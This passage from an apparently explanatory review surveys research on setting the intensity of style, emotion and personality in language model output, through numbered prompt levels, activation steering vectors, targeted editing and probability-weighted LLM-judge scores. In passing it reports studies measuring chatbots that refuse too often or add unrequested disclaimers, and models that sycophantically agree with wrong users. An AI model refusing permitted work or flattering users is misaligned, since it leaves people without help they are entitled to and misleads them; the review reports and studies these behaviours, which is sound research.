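| Attribute (and the one added) | Llama-11B | Gemma-12B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humor (persuasiveness) | 0.81 → 0.33 | 0.95 → 0.74 | 0.92 → 0.88 |
| Persuasiveness (humor) | 0.80 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.70 | 0.93 → 0.83 |
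| Clarity (politeness) | 0.45 → −0.07 | 0.92 → 0.29 | 0.89 → 0.64 |
| Politeness (clarity) | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.72 | 0.96 → 0.92 |
| Formality (assertiveness) | 0.93 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| Assertiveness (formality) | 0.67 → 0.41 | 0.98 → 0.89 | 0.97 → 0.89 |

When the prompt set only one attribute, Gemma and Qwen had correlations between 0.87 and 1.00 across all three tasks for every attribute except clarity. A digit on a scale with both ends explained can be enough to get five texts in the right order. As with the personality prompts discussed earlier, these correlations don't measure how far apart the texts are.

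Clarity was much harder to control. In arguments, Llama's correlation was −0.02 even when clarity was the only attribute, and Gemma's was 0.52. In structured text, Gemma's was only 0.15. This may be because these models learn to write clearly and tend to do so even when the prompt sets the level to 0. The five texts would then differ so little in clarity that the judge's order would be close to random.

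Adding another attribute usually weakened control, but by very different amounts. In stories, Qwen's control of humor barely changed, while Llama's fell sharply. In structured text, where a sentence or two leaves little room for style, Llama's correlation for humor fell from 0.73 to 0.17, and its correlation for formality fell from 0.80 to 0.22 when assertiveness was added. Model size is again a poor explanation, since the smaller Llama-3B reached 0.70 in the same formality test, far above the 11B model's 0.22.

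### What the added attribute does

Labroo and colleagues also held the added attribute at one level while varying the attribute under test, which helps to separate two possible causes of poor control. Changes in the added attribute's strength may be affecting the attribute under test if control fails only when both vary. If control also fails when the added attribute is fixed, its presence in the prompt is enough to disrupt control.

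For humor in Llama's stories, the correlation had already fallen to 0.36 when the persuasiveness level was fixed, and it was 0.33 when that level was random, so most of the loss seems to come from the presence of another instruction. For politeness in Gemma's stories, the correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.86 with clarity fixed and to 0.72 with clarity random, so varying the clarity level matters there too.

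When asked for an argument about online privacy with humor as the only attribute, Llama wrote a serious paragraph at level 0. At levels 1 and 2, it opened with nearly identical sentences, including the same joke about wearing a neon sign. When the prompt also set persuasiveness to 3, even the text at humor level 0 compared modern life to an episode of "Big Brother", "minus the cool prize money". When persuasiveness was the only attribute, all five arguments began with almost the same sentence about relying on the internet. These are single examples, but they suggest that small differences in the digit can have little effect on what the model writes.

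The researchers attribute the losses to models being weak at combining styles. The judge, GPT-4.1, may also contribute, because it has to compare humor in texts that also differ in persuasiveness and may mistake one difference for the other. This is less likely when persuasiveness is fixed, and the losses are still large in that condition, which suggests that the judge isn't the main cause.

The human check was too small to settle this. Three people each said whether they agreed with six of the judge's rankings, one per attribute, and their answers added up to 14 out of a possible 18 points. The ranked texts all came from single-attribute prompts, so the check doesn't cover the cases where control broke down. The participants also saw the judge's ranking before giving their opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree.

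### Personality levels and questionnaires

Personality prompts produce some of the best results for numbered levels. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* introduces Big5-Scaler, a method that describes a trait and then gives its value. For extraversion, the prompt explains that people with a high score are outgoing and enthusiastic, then adds a line such as "Your extraversion score is 80 out of 100". The high correlations reported for this method come from tests that varied one trait from 0 to 90, kept the other four at 50, and then had the models fill in personality questionnaires.

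The results were worse when all five traits were assigned random values. The researchers created 50 such profiles for each of 36 combinations of model, scale and prompt, and compared the assigned values with the questionnaire scores. The root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, ranged from 21.6 to 32.7 points out of 100. If the assigned values were spread evenly, a model that always scored at the midpoint would have an error of about 29 to 32, depending on the scale. Roughly half of the combinations did no better than that.

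Setting several traits at once may have caused some of this error, as in Labroo and colleagues' experiments. But part of the contrast may come from measuring error instead of correlation. The best wording again depended on the model. With traits set on a scale of 0 to 10, replacing a short description of each trait with a detailed one reduced the error from 30.8 to 28.5 for LLaMA3-8B but raised it from 21.6 to 28.9 for Phi4-14B.

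*SAC* describes warmth with adjectives such as "mildly warm" at level 1, "friendly" at level 3 and "extremely warm" at level 5. It tested these three levels on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all much stronger than the models in the Big5-Scaler experiments. The models answered questions such as "How often do you cheer people up?" on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("all the time"). Scores for the target trait were generally below the model's normal score at level 1, close to it at level 3 and above it at level 5.

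This is evidence of graded control over the answers, but the test was easy to do well on. The prompt told the model to operate at a level from 1 to 5 and then asked for an answer on a scale from 1 to 5, so the model could do well by repeating the number. The study also had no condition that used digits without adjectives, so it can't show how much the adjectives helped.

Other traits also moved; raising warmth, for example, lowered distrust and reserve. The paper interprets this as a sign that models have learned a coherent structure of personality. However, the models were told in the prompt that adjusting one trait may affect others, which could have encouraged the effect. Either way, a user who changes one trait can't assume that the rest will stay the same.

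### From questionnaire answers to actual text

Both personality studies rely mainly on models' answers about themselves, and a model that gives itself 5 for warmth may not write warmly. *SAC* lists this as a limitation. *Big5-Scaler* also had pairs of models with random trait values talk to each other for 20 turns. Three LLM judges decided which speaker showed more of a trait, or whether the two were about equal. The judges were right between 35% and 47% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, so the traits were only faintly visible to them in conversation.

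Research on models' normal behavior, without any requested level, suggests the same thing. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical chatbot habits, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers. The answers of 25 models grouped into five consistent traits. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 of these replies.

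The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was 0.09. For guardedness (how cautious a model is), it was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded than average. The correlation was higher for verbosity, at 0.40, but a model's self-description still hardly predicted how many words it wrote.

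Noise in the human ratings can't explain most of this gap, because the correlations for four of the five traits stayed low after Contreras corrected for the ratings' estimated reliability. On responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. A study that checked questionnaires only against LLM judges could therefore overestimate how well the questionnaires predict what people perceive.

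Two papers from 2025 found similar gaps. *The Personality Illusion* reports that stable self-reported traits did not consistently predict how models behaved in tasks. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compared questionnaire results with profiles based on the probabilities that models assign when generating text. Two versions of a Big Five questionnaire had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with each other, but the shorter version's average correlation with the generation profiles was only 0.11, ranging from −0.80 to 0.90 across eight models.

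This evidence is indirect because it concerns models' default traits. Prompts that request warmth at 1 and at 5 may create much larger differences than those between two ordinary chatbots, and larger differences are easier to detect in both questionnaire answers and text. So questionnaire scores may still track requested levels in free text to some extent. But confirming this would require rating the text itself, and the one direct test, the Big5-Scaler conversations, found only a weak effect.

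### What a phrase or an anchor adds to a digit

A phrase such as "mildly annoyed" narrows a request the way a scale anchor does. Gemma and Qwen ordered their texts well with anchors at only the two ends. But none of these experiments compared a bare digit with a phrase or an anchored digit on the same model and task, so they don't show how much the wording helps.

Zhou and colleagues' low errors may come more from how they selected phrases than from using words instead of digits. They tried 20 phrases on each model and kept those that produced the right intensity. The same procedure could work with digits, as long as some digit produces each desired intensity. Phrases may have an advantage because they can describe extremes that a fixed scale leaves out.

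Verbal descriptions of intensity don't guarantee evenly spaced steps or the right order. GPT-4 generated a list of anger phrases in which "neutral, balanced emotion" comes between "mildly annoyed" and "slightly upset". Choosing phrases by their measured effect avoids relying on the list's order, but this has to be repeated for each model and attribute.

Combining attributes requires many more measurements. One attribute at five levels needs five, but two attributes have 25 combinations, and all six of Labroo and colleagues' attributes have 15,625, too many for anyone to test phrases for them all. A user who has found a phrase that gives the right formality on its own would have to check it again after adding a request for assertiveness.

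## Setting the intensity inside the model instead of in the prompt

Activation steering changes the numbers a model computes while it writes, instead of the wording of the prompt. The user still chooses a strength, but this is a multiplier in a calculation, so the model doesn't have to interpret it as text. The method requires access to the model's internals, which is possible with open models but usually not with ordinary chat services.

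### How a steering vector works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list in each of its dozens of layers. If joyful texts produce systematically different activations from other texts, the difference gives a direction, and shifting the activations in that direction should make the model's text more joyful.

Diallo and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, built such directions for a Llama-3 8B variant. They ran about 54,000 Reddit comments through the model, each carrying a human label for one of six emotions or for neutral. For each layer i, they averaged the activations over all comments with the target emotion t, then did the same for each of the s other categories, c₁ to c_s. The steering vector v is the difference:

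v⁽ⁱ⁾(t) = ā⁽ⁱ⁾(t) − (1/s) Σⱼ ā⁽ⁱ⁾(cⱼ)

While the model writes its reply to a prompt x, a program adds this vector, multiplied by a strength λ, to the activations a of every layer at every token:

â⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = a⁽ⁱ⁾(x) + λ · v⁽ⁱ⁾(t)

Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for joyful comments and (1, 2) for the rest. The steering vector would be the difference, (2, −1), and a λ of 0.15 would add (0.3, −0.15) to the activations each time. A negative λ would steer away from joy.

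The formula controls the size of the push, but not how joyful the reply will be. Doubling λ doubles what the program adds at each layer, but later layers do not transform the result proportionally, and the intensity readers perceive also depends on how joyful the reply would have been anyway. A λ of 0.2 therefore does not necessarily produce a 2 out of 10, and someone still has to measure what each strength produces.

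### What readers perceived

Diallo and colleagues did this with the 190 readers described earlier. They generated texts from 19 prompts, such as a request for a fairy tale or a comparison of coffee and tea, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. The readers gave over 7,000 ratings of emotional intensity and comprehensibility, both on a scale from 0 to 7. The table shows the average perceived intensity of the target emotion for five of the six emotions, and the comprehensibility of the texts steered toward disgust.

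| λ | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Joy | Sadness | Comprehensibility (disgust texts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.57 | 1.35 | 5.83 |
| 0.05 | 1.11 | 0.78 | 1.35 | 3.46 | 1.34 | 5.86 |
| 0.10 | 1.97 | 1.32 | 2.29 | 3.57 | 1.96 | 5.87 |
| 0.15 | 1.63 | 1.98 | 2.17 | 3.81 | 2.30 | 5.70 |
| 0.20 | 2.34 | 3.21 | 2.53 | 4.11 | 2.92 | 4.97 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 | 4.54 | 4.03 | 4.28 | 3.23 | 4.66 |
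| 0.30 | 3.36 | 4.60 | 4.50 | 4.63 | 3.68 | 3.47 |
| 0.35 | 3.10 | 4.86 | 4.80 | 3.83 | 3.54 | 2.77 |

Readers clearly noticed the steering for these five emotions. The rating for the sixth, surprise, fell from 1.47 without steering to 1.18 at the highest strength.

The steps are uneven, however. The first 0.05 of λ added almost nothing to disgust, while going from 0.15 to 0.25 added 2.56 points, more than half of the total rise. Joy, anger and sadness all fell at the last step. The same λ also gave different intensities for different emotions. At 0.25, disgust scored 4.54 but anger only 2.95. A user who wanted equal steps would need a separate conversion table for each emotion.

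The range of λ that preserves text quality is also narrow. Diallo and colleagues recommend a λ of about 0.15, because quality declines beyond it. But at that strength the five emotions had risen by only 0.7 to 1.3 points on a scale of 7, and disgust averaged just 1.98. For some emotions, the limit is lower than it needs to be. Fear reached 4.03 at a λ of 0.25, while comprehensibility fell only from 5.79 to 5.22. Comprehensibility fell much further with strong disgust, as the last column of the table shows.

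Steering with a vector for one emotion also produced related emotions. When the researchers steered toward anger at 0.25, readers rated the texts 2.95 for anger and 2.57 for disgust. The overlap may partly reflect how people read, because anger and disgust often occur together, but the anger setting still didn't control anger alone.

In Diallo and colleagues' own examples, steering the style also changed the content, so their comparison of style to a filter laid over unchanged content doesn't fit well. Asked to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about neon clothes, spaghetti and board games. With anger at 0.2, the steered model wrote that the children had to wear the same clothes every day and the mother couldn't afford a washing machine. The vector made the text angrier partly by making the family poor. That may be harmless in a story, but it would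 be a serious fault in an email whose facts had to stay the same.

The study provides good evidence that people can perceive graded steering in this model. It does not show that steering works better than a number in the prompt, because it had no condition in which a prompt requested the emotion at a numbered level.

### Readers agree on averages

Individual readers often disagreed about the same text. Diallo and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between texts. Across the five emotions that responded to steering, the correlation for a single reader ranged from 0.24 (sadness) to 0.43 (disgust). The higher figures given earlier, 0.71 to 0.87, are for averages of ten readers.

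Averaging helps because individual quirks partly cancel. If r is the reliability of one reader, the standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average over k readers:

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.43 and k = 10, this gives 0.88, almost exactly the value found for disgust. By the same formula, the average would have to include nearly 20 readers to reach 0.9 for anger and nearly 30 for sadness. For surprise, the average of ten readers reached only 0.28, as would be expected when the texts hardly differed in that emotion.

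Even a perfectly calibrated λ would set only the average perceived intensity, and readers could easily disagree about how intense a given text is. At a λ of 0.25, the ratings for disgust had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, which includes differences between prompts.

DistilRoBERTa, a small model trained to recognise emotions, scored disgust, fear and joy at about 0.9 to 1.0 out of 1 at the highest strength, while no human average for any emotion reached 5 out of 7. One likely reason is that DistilRoBERTa outputs the probability that a text belongs to an emotion category, so a text that expresses mild but unmistakable disgust can score close to 1.

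The correlation between the eight human averages and the eight automatic ones was nevertheless 0.985 for disgust and 0.973 for fear. As before, high correlations don't make the two sets of scores interchangeable. For anger, the automatic score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while the scorer's disgust score for the same texts rose above 0.5. Anyone who tuned the anger setting with this scorer would have concluded that the setting barely worked.

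### Prompting against steering

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest direct comparison. Its benchmark, PsySET, covers prompts, steering vectors and further training on four open models. The prompts set the intensity with words such as "slightly" or "intensely", not digits, and some included examples of emotional text. For further training, the researchers tested DPO and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples, and varied the intensity by changing the number of training steps.

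The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first column of figures is the share of open-ended replies in which GPT-4o recognised the target emotion. GPT-4o also rated fluency and coherence from 1 to 5.

| Method | Emotion recognised | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples, medium wording | 74.6% | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt without examples, strong wording | 77.5% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
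| Prompt with examples, medium wording | 84.6% | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Prompt with examples, strong wording | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector in two middle layers, strength 3 | 50.3% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Vector in two middle layers, strength 5 | 74.5% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Vector in all layers, strength 0.55 | 72.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Vector in all layers, strength 0.80 | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
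| DPO | 57.8% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Prompts with examples gave the best combination of recognisable emotion and readable text. A vector could beat them on recognition, but only at a strength that ruined the writing. Banayeeanzade and colleagues scale each vector to a length of 1 before multiplying it, so their units differ from those in the German study. The useful strengths ran from about 1 to 8 for a few layers but from 0.2 to 0.8 for all layers, so a strength copied from one setup into another is meaningless.

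They conclude that vectors control intensity better than prompt wording does. Stronger wording barely changed the share of replies in which GPT-4o recognised the emotion, while higher vector strengths raised it steadily. But recognition is a poor measure of intensity, because GPT-4o can recognise anger just as surely in an irritated reply as in a furious one. The stronger evidence comes from a small test in which five of the researchers each judged 200 pairs of replies, some produced by the same method at different strengths. They chose the reply with the higher strength more consistently when it was set by vectors than by prompt wording. Agreement between the five was moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.59, where 1 is perfect), and readers with no stake in the result would have been a better choice.

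The personality tests show a different form of the same weakness in prompts. With prompts that specified high extraversion and included examples, nearly every answer to everyday situations scored 5 out of 5. Vectors applied to a few layers matched or beat the best prompt in these situations and in a test of writing style, but a vector applied to all layers damaged the answers to a simple questionnaire.

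Zhou and colleagues had compared prompting with editing the activations a year earlier. They assigned a steering strength to each of their ten levels and measured the texts with the comparison-based ratings already described. Prompting matched or beat activation editing. Their best prompts used phrases selected for each model, so this result is only weak evidence about prompts that use an untested digit.

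*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions instead of tone. It mainly used Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and induced emotions with either prompts or vectors. In one task, the model chose between a guaranteed amount S and a chance p of winning a larger amount G. The expected advantage of gambling is pG − S, so a 10% chance of $100 beats a guaranteed $5 by $5 on average. Without an induced emotion, the model's choices followed this expected advantage almost exactly.

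In people, fear usually reduces risk-taking. When the prompt described even mild fear, the model never gambled, however good the odds. A fear vector made it gamble less, but it still gambled more often when the expected advantage was larger. The researchers also estimated how much less each extra dollar is worth to the model as amounts grow, using the function u(x) = x^ρ. At ρ = 1, value is proportional to the amount. At ρ = 0.5, $100 is worth only twice as much as $25, so a 50% chance of $100 is worth the same as a certain $25. Strengthening the fear vector lowered ρ gradually, whereas softer wording in the prompt did not reliably moderate the effect.

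The model's written reasoning suggests why. After an emotional prompt, the model reasoned calmly about how a frightened person ought to choose, then applied the conclusion as a rule. A rule such as "fear means avoiding gambles" has no obvious version for mild fear. With a vector, the reasoning itself sounded frightened.

Steering was less dependable in other respects. Its effects were smaller, varied more between tasks, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Angry people tend to give less to welfare recipients, but the anger vector made the model give more. Tak and colleagues measured choices, so their results may not carry over to how angry or frightened a text sounds. This study and PsySET also come from largely the same group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

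### Aiming at a chosen score

Ordinary steering pushes by the same amount whether the text is too mild or already too strong. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, replaced the fixed push with one that depends on the distance to a target. They first rescale an attribute's score R to run from 0 to 1:

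R̂(x) = (R(x) − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

For a target τ, the method tries to minimize the expected value of (R̂(x) − τ)², so overshooting and undershooting the target by the same amount count equally. For example, a request for 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 becomes a τ of 0.5.

A text can be scored only once it is finished, which is too late to steer it. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small network V, called a value function, to predict the final score from the activations at any point in the text. The training target at each point blends the final score with V's own predictions from later in the same text, so the researchers don't have to complete every half-written text many times to find its average score.

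At each token, the program adjusts the activations h in the model's last layer:

h ← h − α ∇(V(h) − τ)²

Here ∇ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which a quantity increases fastest, and α sets the step size. Working out the gradient of the square gives

h ← h − 2α (V(h) − τ) ∇V(h)

If V predicts 0.8 and the target is 0.5, the bracket is 0.3 and the step lowers the predicted score. If V predicts 0.3, the bracket is −0.2 and the step raises the score. If V predicts 0.5, the program changes nothing. The correction shrinks as the prediction approaches the target. For several attributes, the program adds up the squared errors.

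This study did include a numeric prompt, which explained the scale and listed the target values. The researchers tested Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini on general questions and programming tasks, each with five attributes scored from 0 to 4. The attributes for general questions were helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They left out replies that already matched the target values and counted how many of the rest matched all five after the intervention.

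The numeric prompt succeeded in 2.2% to 9.5% of cases, depending on the model and target, and targeted editing succeeded in 6.6% to 30.7%. Targeted editing did better in every setting, but most of its replies still failed. The criterion is strict because a reply must get all five attributes right. If the attributes were independent, a model would need to hit each one about 79% of the time to succeed in 30.7% of cases.

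For Llama with a target of 2 on all five programming attributes, the average summed distance from the target was 2.95 points without any control, 2.85 with the prompt and 1.95 with targeted editing. For one target on general questions, it fell only from 2.19 to 2.17 with the prompt and 2.16 with editing. The paper reports improvements of up to 5.1 times over the best competing method, but its own results give at most 2.7 times. The 5.1 figure matches a comparison with the numeric prompt, which was not the strongest competitor in that setting.

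V learned from scores given by ArmoRM, a reward model trained to score replies. The test results appear to rely on ArmoRM too, so they measure how well the method reaches the scores ArmoRM assigns, and readers may rate the same replies differently.

### When a stronger push has the opposite effect

A steering strength is useful only if raising it moves the behavior in one direction. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) checked this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three datasets and calculated the rank correlation between strength and behavior for each of the nine model-dataset combinations.

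A vector based on the difference between averages, as in the German study, had a mean correlation of −0.12. A method that rotates the activations had a mean of −0.29, and one that filters them −0.23. Prompts with examples did better, at 0.46. Steering may still have worked as intended for some combinations, since positive and negative correlations can partly cancel in an average, but a user couldn't assume that a higher setting would have the intended effect.

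Gemma-2-9B, for example, responded irregularly to increases in strength. On one dataset, the difference vector gave 38.3% honest answers at a strength of 80, 13.4% at 120 and 23.2% at 180. On another, about 75% of answers were honest at 80 and 120, but only 0.9% were at 180. At 180 on this second dataset, only 46% of responses were either honest or sycophantic, and the rest were different answers or refusals. This suggests that the highest strength stopped the model from working properly, so some of the irregularity may come from testing strengths far beyond the useful range.

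Chen and colleagues propose stretching the activations instead of shifting them. From 200 pairs of prompts, they identify a set of directions along which sycophantic and honest cases differ most. They then split each activation, measured from a fixed reference point μ, into the part s that lies along those directions and the remainder r:

h̃ = μ + β²s + βr

At β = 1 this returns the original activation. At β = 1.5 it multiplies s by 2.25 and r by 1.5, which makes the relevant part more prominent. The mean correlation rose to 0.92. The researchers found by experiment that honesty increases with β, and they don't claim to know why stretching should have this effect. They measured the share of honest answers, not how sycophantic any one reply sounds.

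The prompt can also override a steering vector. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. They then fitted a line that predicts the resulting trait scores from the model's activations and used its direction for steering. Because the scores are graded, this might give finer control than a contrast between two groups.

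The vectors worked reasonably well in a forced choice. The model had to pick the five statements that suited it best from ten, half of them extraverted and half introverted, and a higher strength moved its choices toward extraversion. The choices changed in jumps, partly because there were only five to make, and the jumps came at unevenly spaced strengths. Beyond a strength of 0.4 in either direction, the output became gibberish. The vectors had little influence on open-ended writing, and additional context in the prompt easily overrode them. A setting that worked in a questionnaire without other context may therefore have little effect on an assistant with a detailed system prompt.

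Applying several vectors at once causes a further problem, similar to the interference between two levels in one prompt. Researchers normally derive each vector from an unsteered model, but once the first vector has shifted the activations, the second may no longer point toward its trait. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, derived each new vector from a mixture of normal activations and activations already shifted by the earlier vectors at random strengths. This let them raise extraversion and neuroticism in Llama-3-8B while lowering agreeableness. Independently derived vectors made the output incoherent when used for the same combination.

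### When one judge both tunes and tests the control

GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for the trait, and Hoppe and colleagues used its scores both to choose the steering strengths for these personality sliders and to show that the sliders worked. Using the same scorer for both is a common weakness in this research. The replies were also at most 20 tokens long and responded to questionnaire statements such as "I am the life of the party", so the test hardly resembles ordinary writing.

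The problem is that tuning selects for the judge's errors along with the real effect. Suppose a judge's score J is the perceived intensity T plus an error E, perhaps because the judge overrates exclamation marks. If T and E are independent and roughly normally distributed, the share of a high score that reflects real intensity is on average

Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

When perceived intensity and the judge's error vary equally, texts selected for scoring 10 points above average are only 5 points above average in perceived intensity. Scoring them again with the same judge still puts them 10 points above average. A method that searches for whatever raises the score can do worse, because it may find features that affect only the error.

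*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (Yong, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge in a similar way. Its method, EmoVec, starts with pairs of neutral and emotional replies to the same situation. The judge scores the replies, and only pairs with high enough scores contribute to the steering vectors. The paper then uses scores from 0 to 100 as its evidence that the vectors control emotional intensity.

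For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score over eight emotions was 69.5 without steering and rose to 72.5, 76.2 and 84.2 at strengths of 5, 10 and 50. The high unsteered average, which included a score of 80 for joy, left little room for scores to rise. Unsteered scores may have been high because the researchers wrote the situations to suit each emotion. Scores for individual emotions also changed less regularly with strength than the averages did. For Llama-3.1-8B, disgust went from 51.3 to 61.6 at a strength of 5, fell to 54.2 at 10 and rose to 63.1 at 50.

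It is unclear why the emotion vectors that Yong and colleagues construct should represent emotions. As the paper describes the method, they calculate the average shift from neutral to emotional replies for each emotion, subtract it, and treat what remains as variation between situations. They then remove the largest components of that variation and use the strongest remaining direction as the emotion vector. But the average shift they subtract is essentially what a difference-of-averages method would use as the emotion vector. Rising judge scores alone are not enough to show that the remaining direction represents the emotion.

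Yong and colleagues checked the judge's scores against human judgments and also report a human evaluation, which makes their results more credible than the judge's scores alone would. The check is most informative on steered texts, because a judge's scores can match human ratings on ordinary replies and still be too high for the particular wording that a vector produces. Readers would also need to rate each text's intensity without knowing its strength setting.

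## How a judgement becomes a digit, and why the scale's format changes it

An LLM judge that prints a 7 has usually given some probability to other scores. Suppose it rates the anger of an email from 0 to 10 and gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3. The most likely score is 7, while the probability-weighted mean is 7.1. If the program samples at a temperature of 1, two independent runs with the same model and email have a 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.38 chance of printing the same score, so they disagree 62% of the time.

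Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the agreement to 50%, and near zero the printed score is always 7. The score is stable because it doesn't reflect the other probabilities, which contain useful information. A second email with probabilities of 0.3 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.2 on 8 would also get a 7, even though its mean is only 6.9.

### Using the probabilities instead of the printed digit

Researchers who can see the probabilities can calculate the mean directly:

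mean = Σ n · p(n) / Σ p(n)

Here n is each score on the scale, and p(n) is its probability. The division corrects for any probability the model gives to tokens that aren't scores. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which had models answer on a scale from 0 to 5, also calculates the variance, Σ (n − mean)² p(n). One request therefore gives both a score and its uncertainty, which for the first email is a standard deviation of 0.7 points (a variance of 0.49).

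Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether the mean is better than the most likely score. Their judges scored pairs of chatbot responses, in most settings from 1 to 9, and the researchers checked whether the judges favoured the response people preferred. The mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judge scored each response separately and without written reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy on one set of pairs from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

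Much of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores were equal for 17% of the pairs and Llama's for 35%, and comparing the means identified the right response in about 70% of these ties. Using a 99-point scale instead of a 9-point one was a poor substitute for using the mean, since GPT-4o's ties rose slightly to 20% and Llama's fell only to 24%.

One likely reason is that models favor round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined how LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. More than 92% of the probability among the leading tokens fell on multiples of five, which make up 21 of the 101 options. On a scale from 0 to 20, the share was still 67% to 70%. If the same holds for intensity, a 100-point anger scale would have only about twenty levels in practice.

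Written reasoning before the score makes the probabilities less informative. For GPT-4o, it reduced the standard deviation from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the 9-point scale. Once the model has written that a text is "quite angry", the digit is nearly settled, and the remaining uncertainty is about what other reasoning it could have written. When the mean was used as the score, Llama's accuracy was 79.3% without reasoning and 72.7% with it. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2026) reports a similar effect when models rated the emotional intensity of speakers in videos. Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning completely, and its probability-weighted scores still clustered around whole numbers.

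### Why "10" causes trouble

Licht also had to change the scale, because most of the models have no single token for "10" and write it as "1" followed by "0". Human coders had rated parliamentary speeches for emotional arousal from 0 to 10, so Licht asked the models for scores from 1 to 9 and rescaled the human averages to match.

Suppose a judge scores a furious speech, and the first token of its answer is "9" with a probability of 0.6, "8" with 0.1 and "1" with 0.3. A researcher who reads that "1" as a score of 1 gets a mean of 6.5. If "0" follows "1" 95% of the time, the correct mean is about 9.1. The error is worst for the most intense texts, because they are likely to score 10.

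*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) gives a correction for two-digit answers. The probability of "10" is the probability of "1" as the first token multiplied by the probability of "0" as the next token after "1". A "1" counts as a score of 1 only if the answer ends there. An online service usually reports probabilities for the second token only for the answer it printed. If that answer was 9, the researcher needs another request that starts the answer with "1" to get the probability of "0" after it. A scale that ends at 9 avoids this problem, and so does using only the printed scores.

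A less important gap is that many services list only the 20 or so most likely tokens, so some scores may be missing. Licht gives missing scores a probability of 0, while *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) uses 0.00001. The choice hardly affects the mean if the listed scores cover nearly all the probability. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* checks this coverage and excludes cases where the valid answers among the top five tokens have a combined probability below 90%.

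### The same text on different scales

*Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) measures how much the answer format affects a model's scores. Models rated texts for harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness using scales from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10, five labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and yes or no. Most of the models had only 7 billion parameters.

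A smaller test on harmlessness compared Llama-2 7B with GPT-4, using Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement). For Llama, agreement between the two numerical scales was 0.68, but agreement between the 1-to-5 scale and the five labels was only 0.05. For GPT-4, the same comparisons gave 0.94 and 0.91, though agreement between yes-or-no answers and the 1-to-10 scale was lower, at 0.79.

Sampling wasn't the main reason Llama's scores on the two numerical scales disagreed. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.1, Llama's repeated scores on the 1-to-5 scale became almost identical, but agreement between the two scales stayed at 0.69. The very poor result for the labels may be partly due to an unclear question, because the prompt template named a criterion and listed the options but gave no statement to agree or disagree with.

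Later papers cite this study as showing that models' relative preferences are often consistent while their absolute ratings are not. The study supports only the claim about ratings, because Lee and colleagues never asked a model which of two texts was better.

### Tracing the judgement inside the model

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives the broader description. The researchers looked for the cause of such contradictions inside five open models: Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma-3-12B and 27B. The models judged grammar, the logical relation between two sentences, the similarity of two sentences, the helpfulness of responses and the positivity of Yelp reviews. For each text, the researchers used one prompt to request a rating from 1 to 5 and another to request a category such as yes or no.

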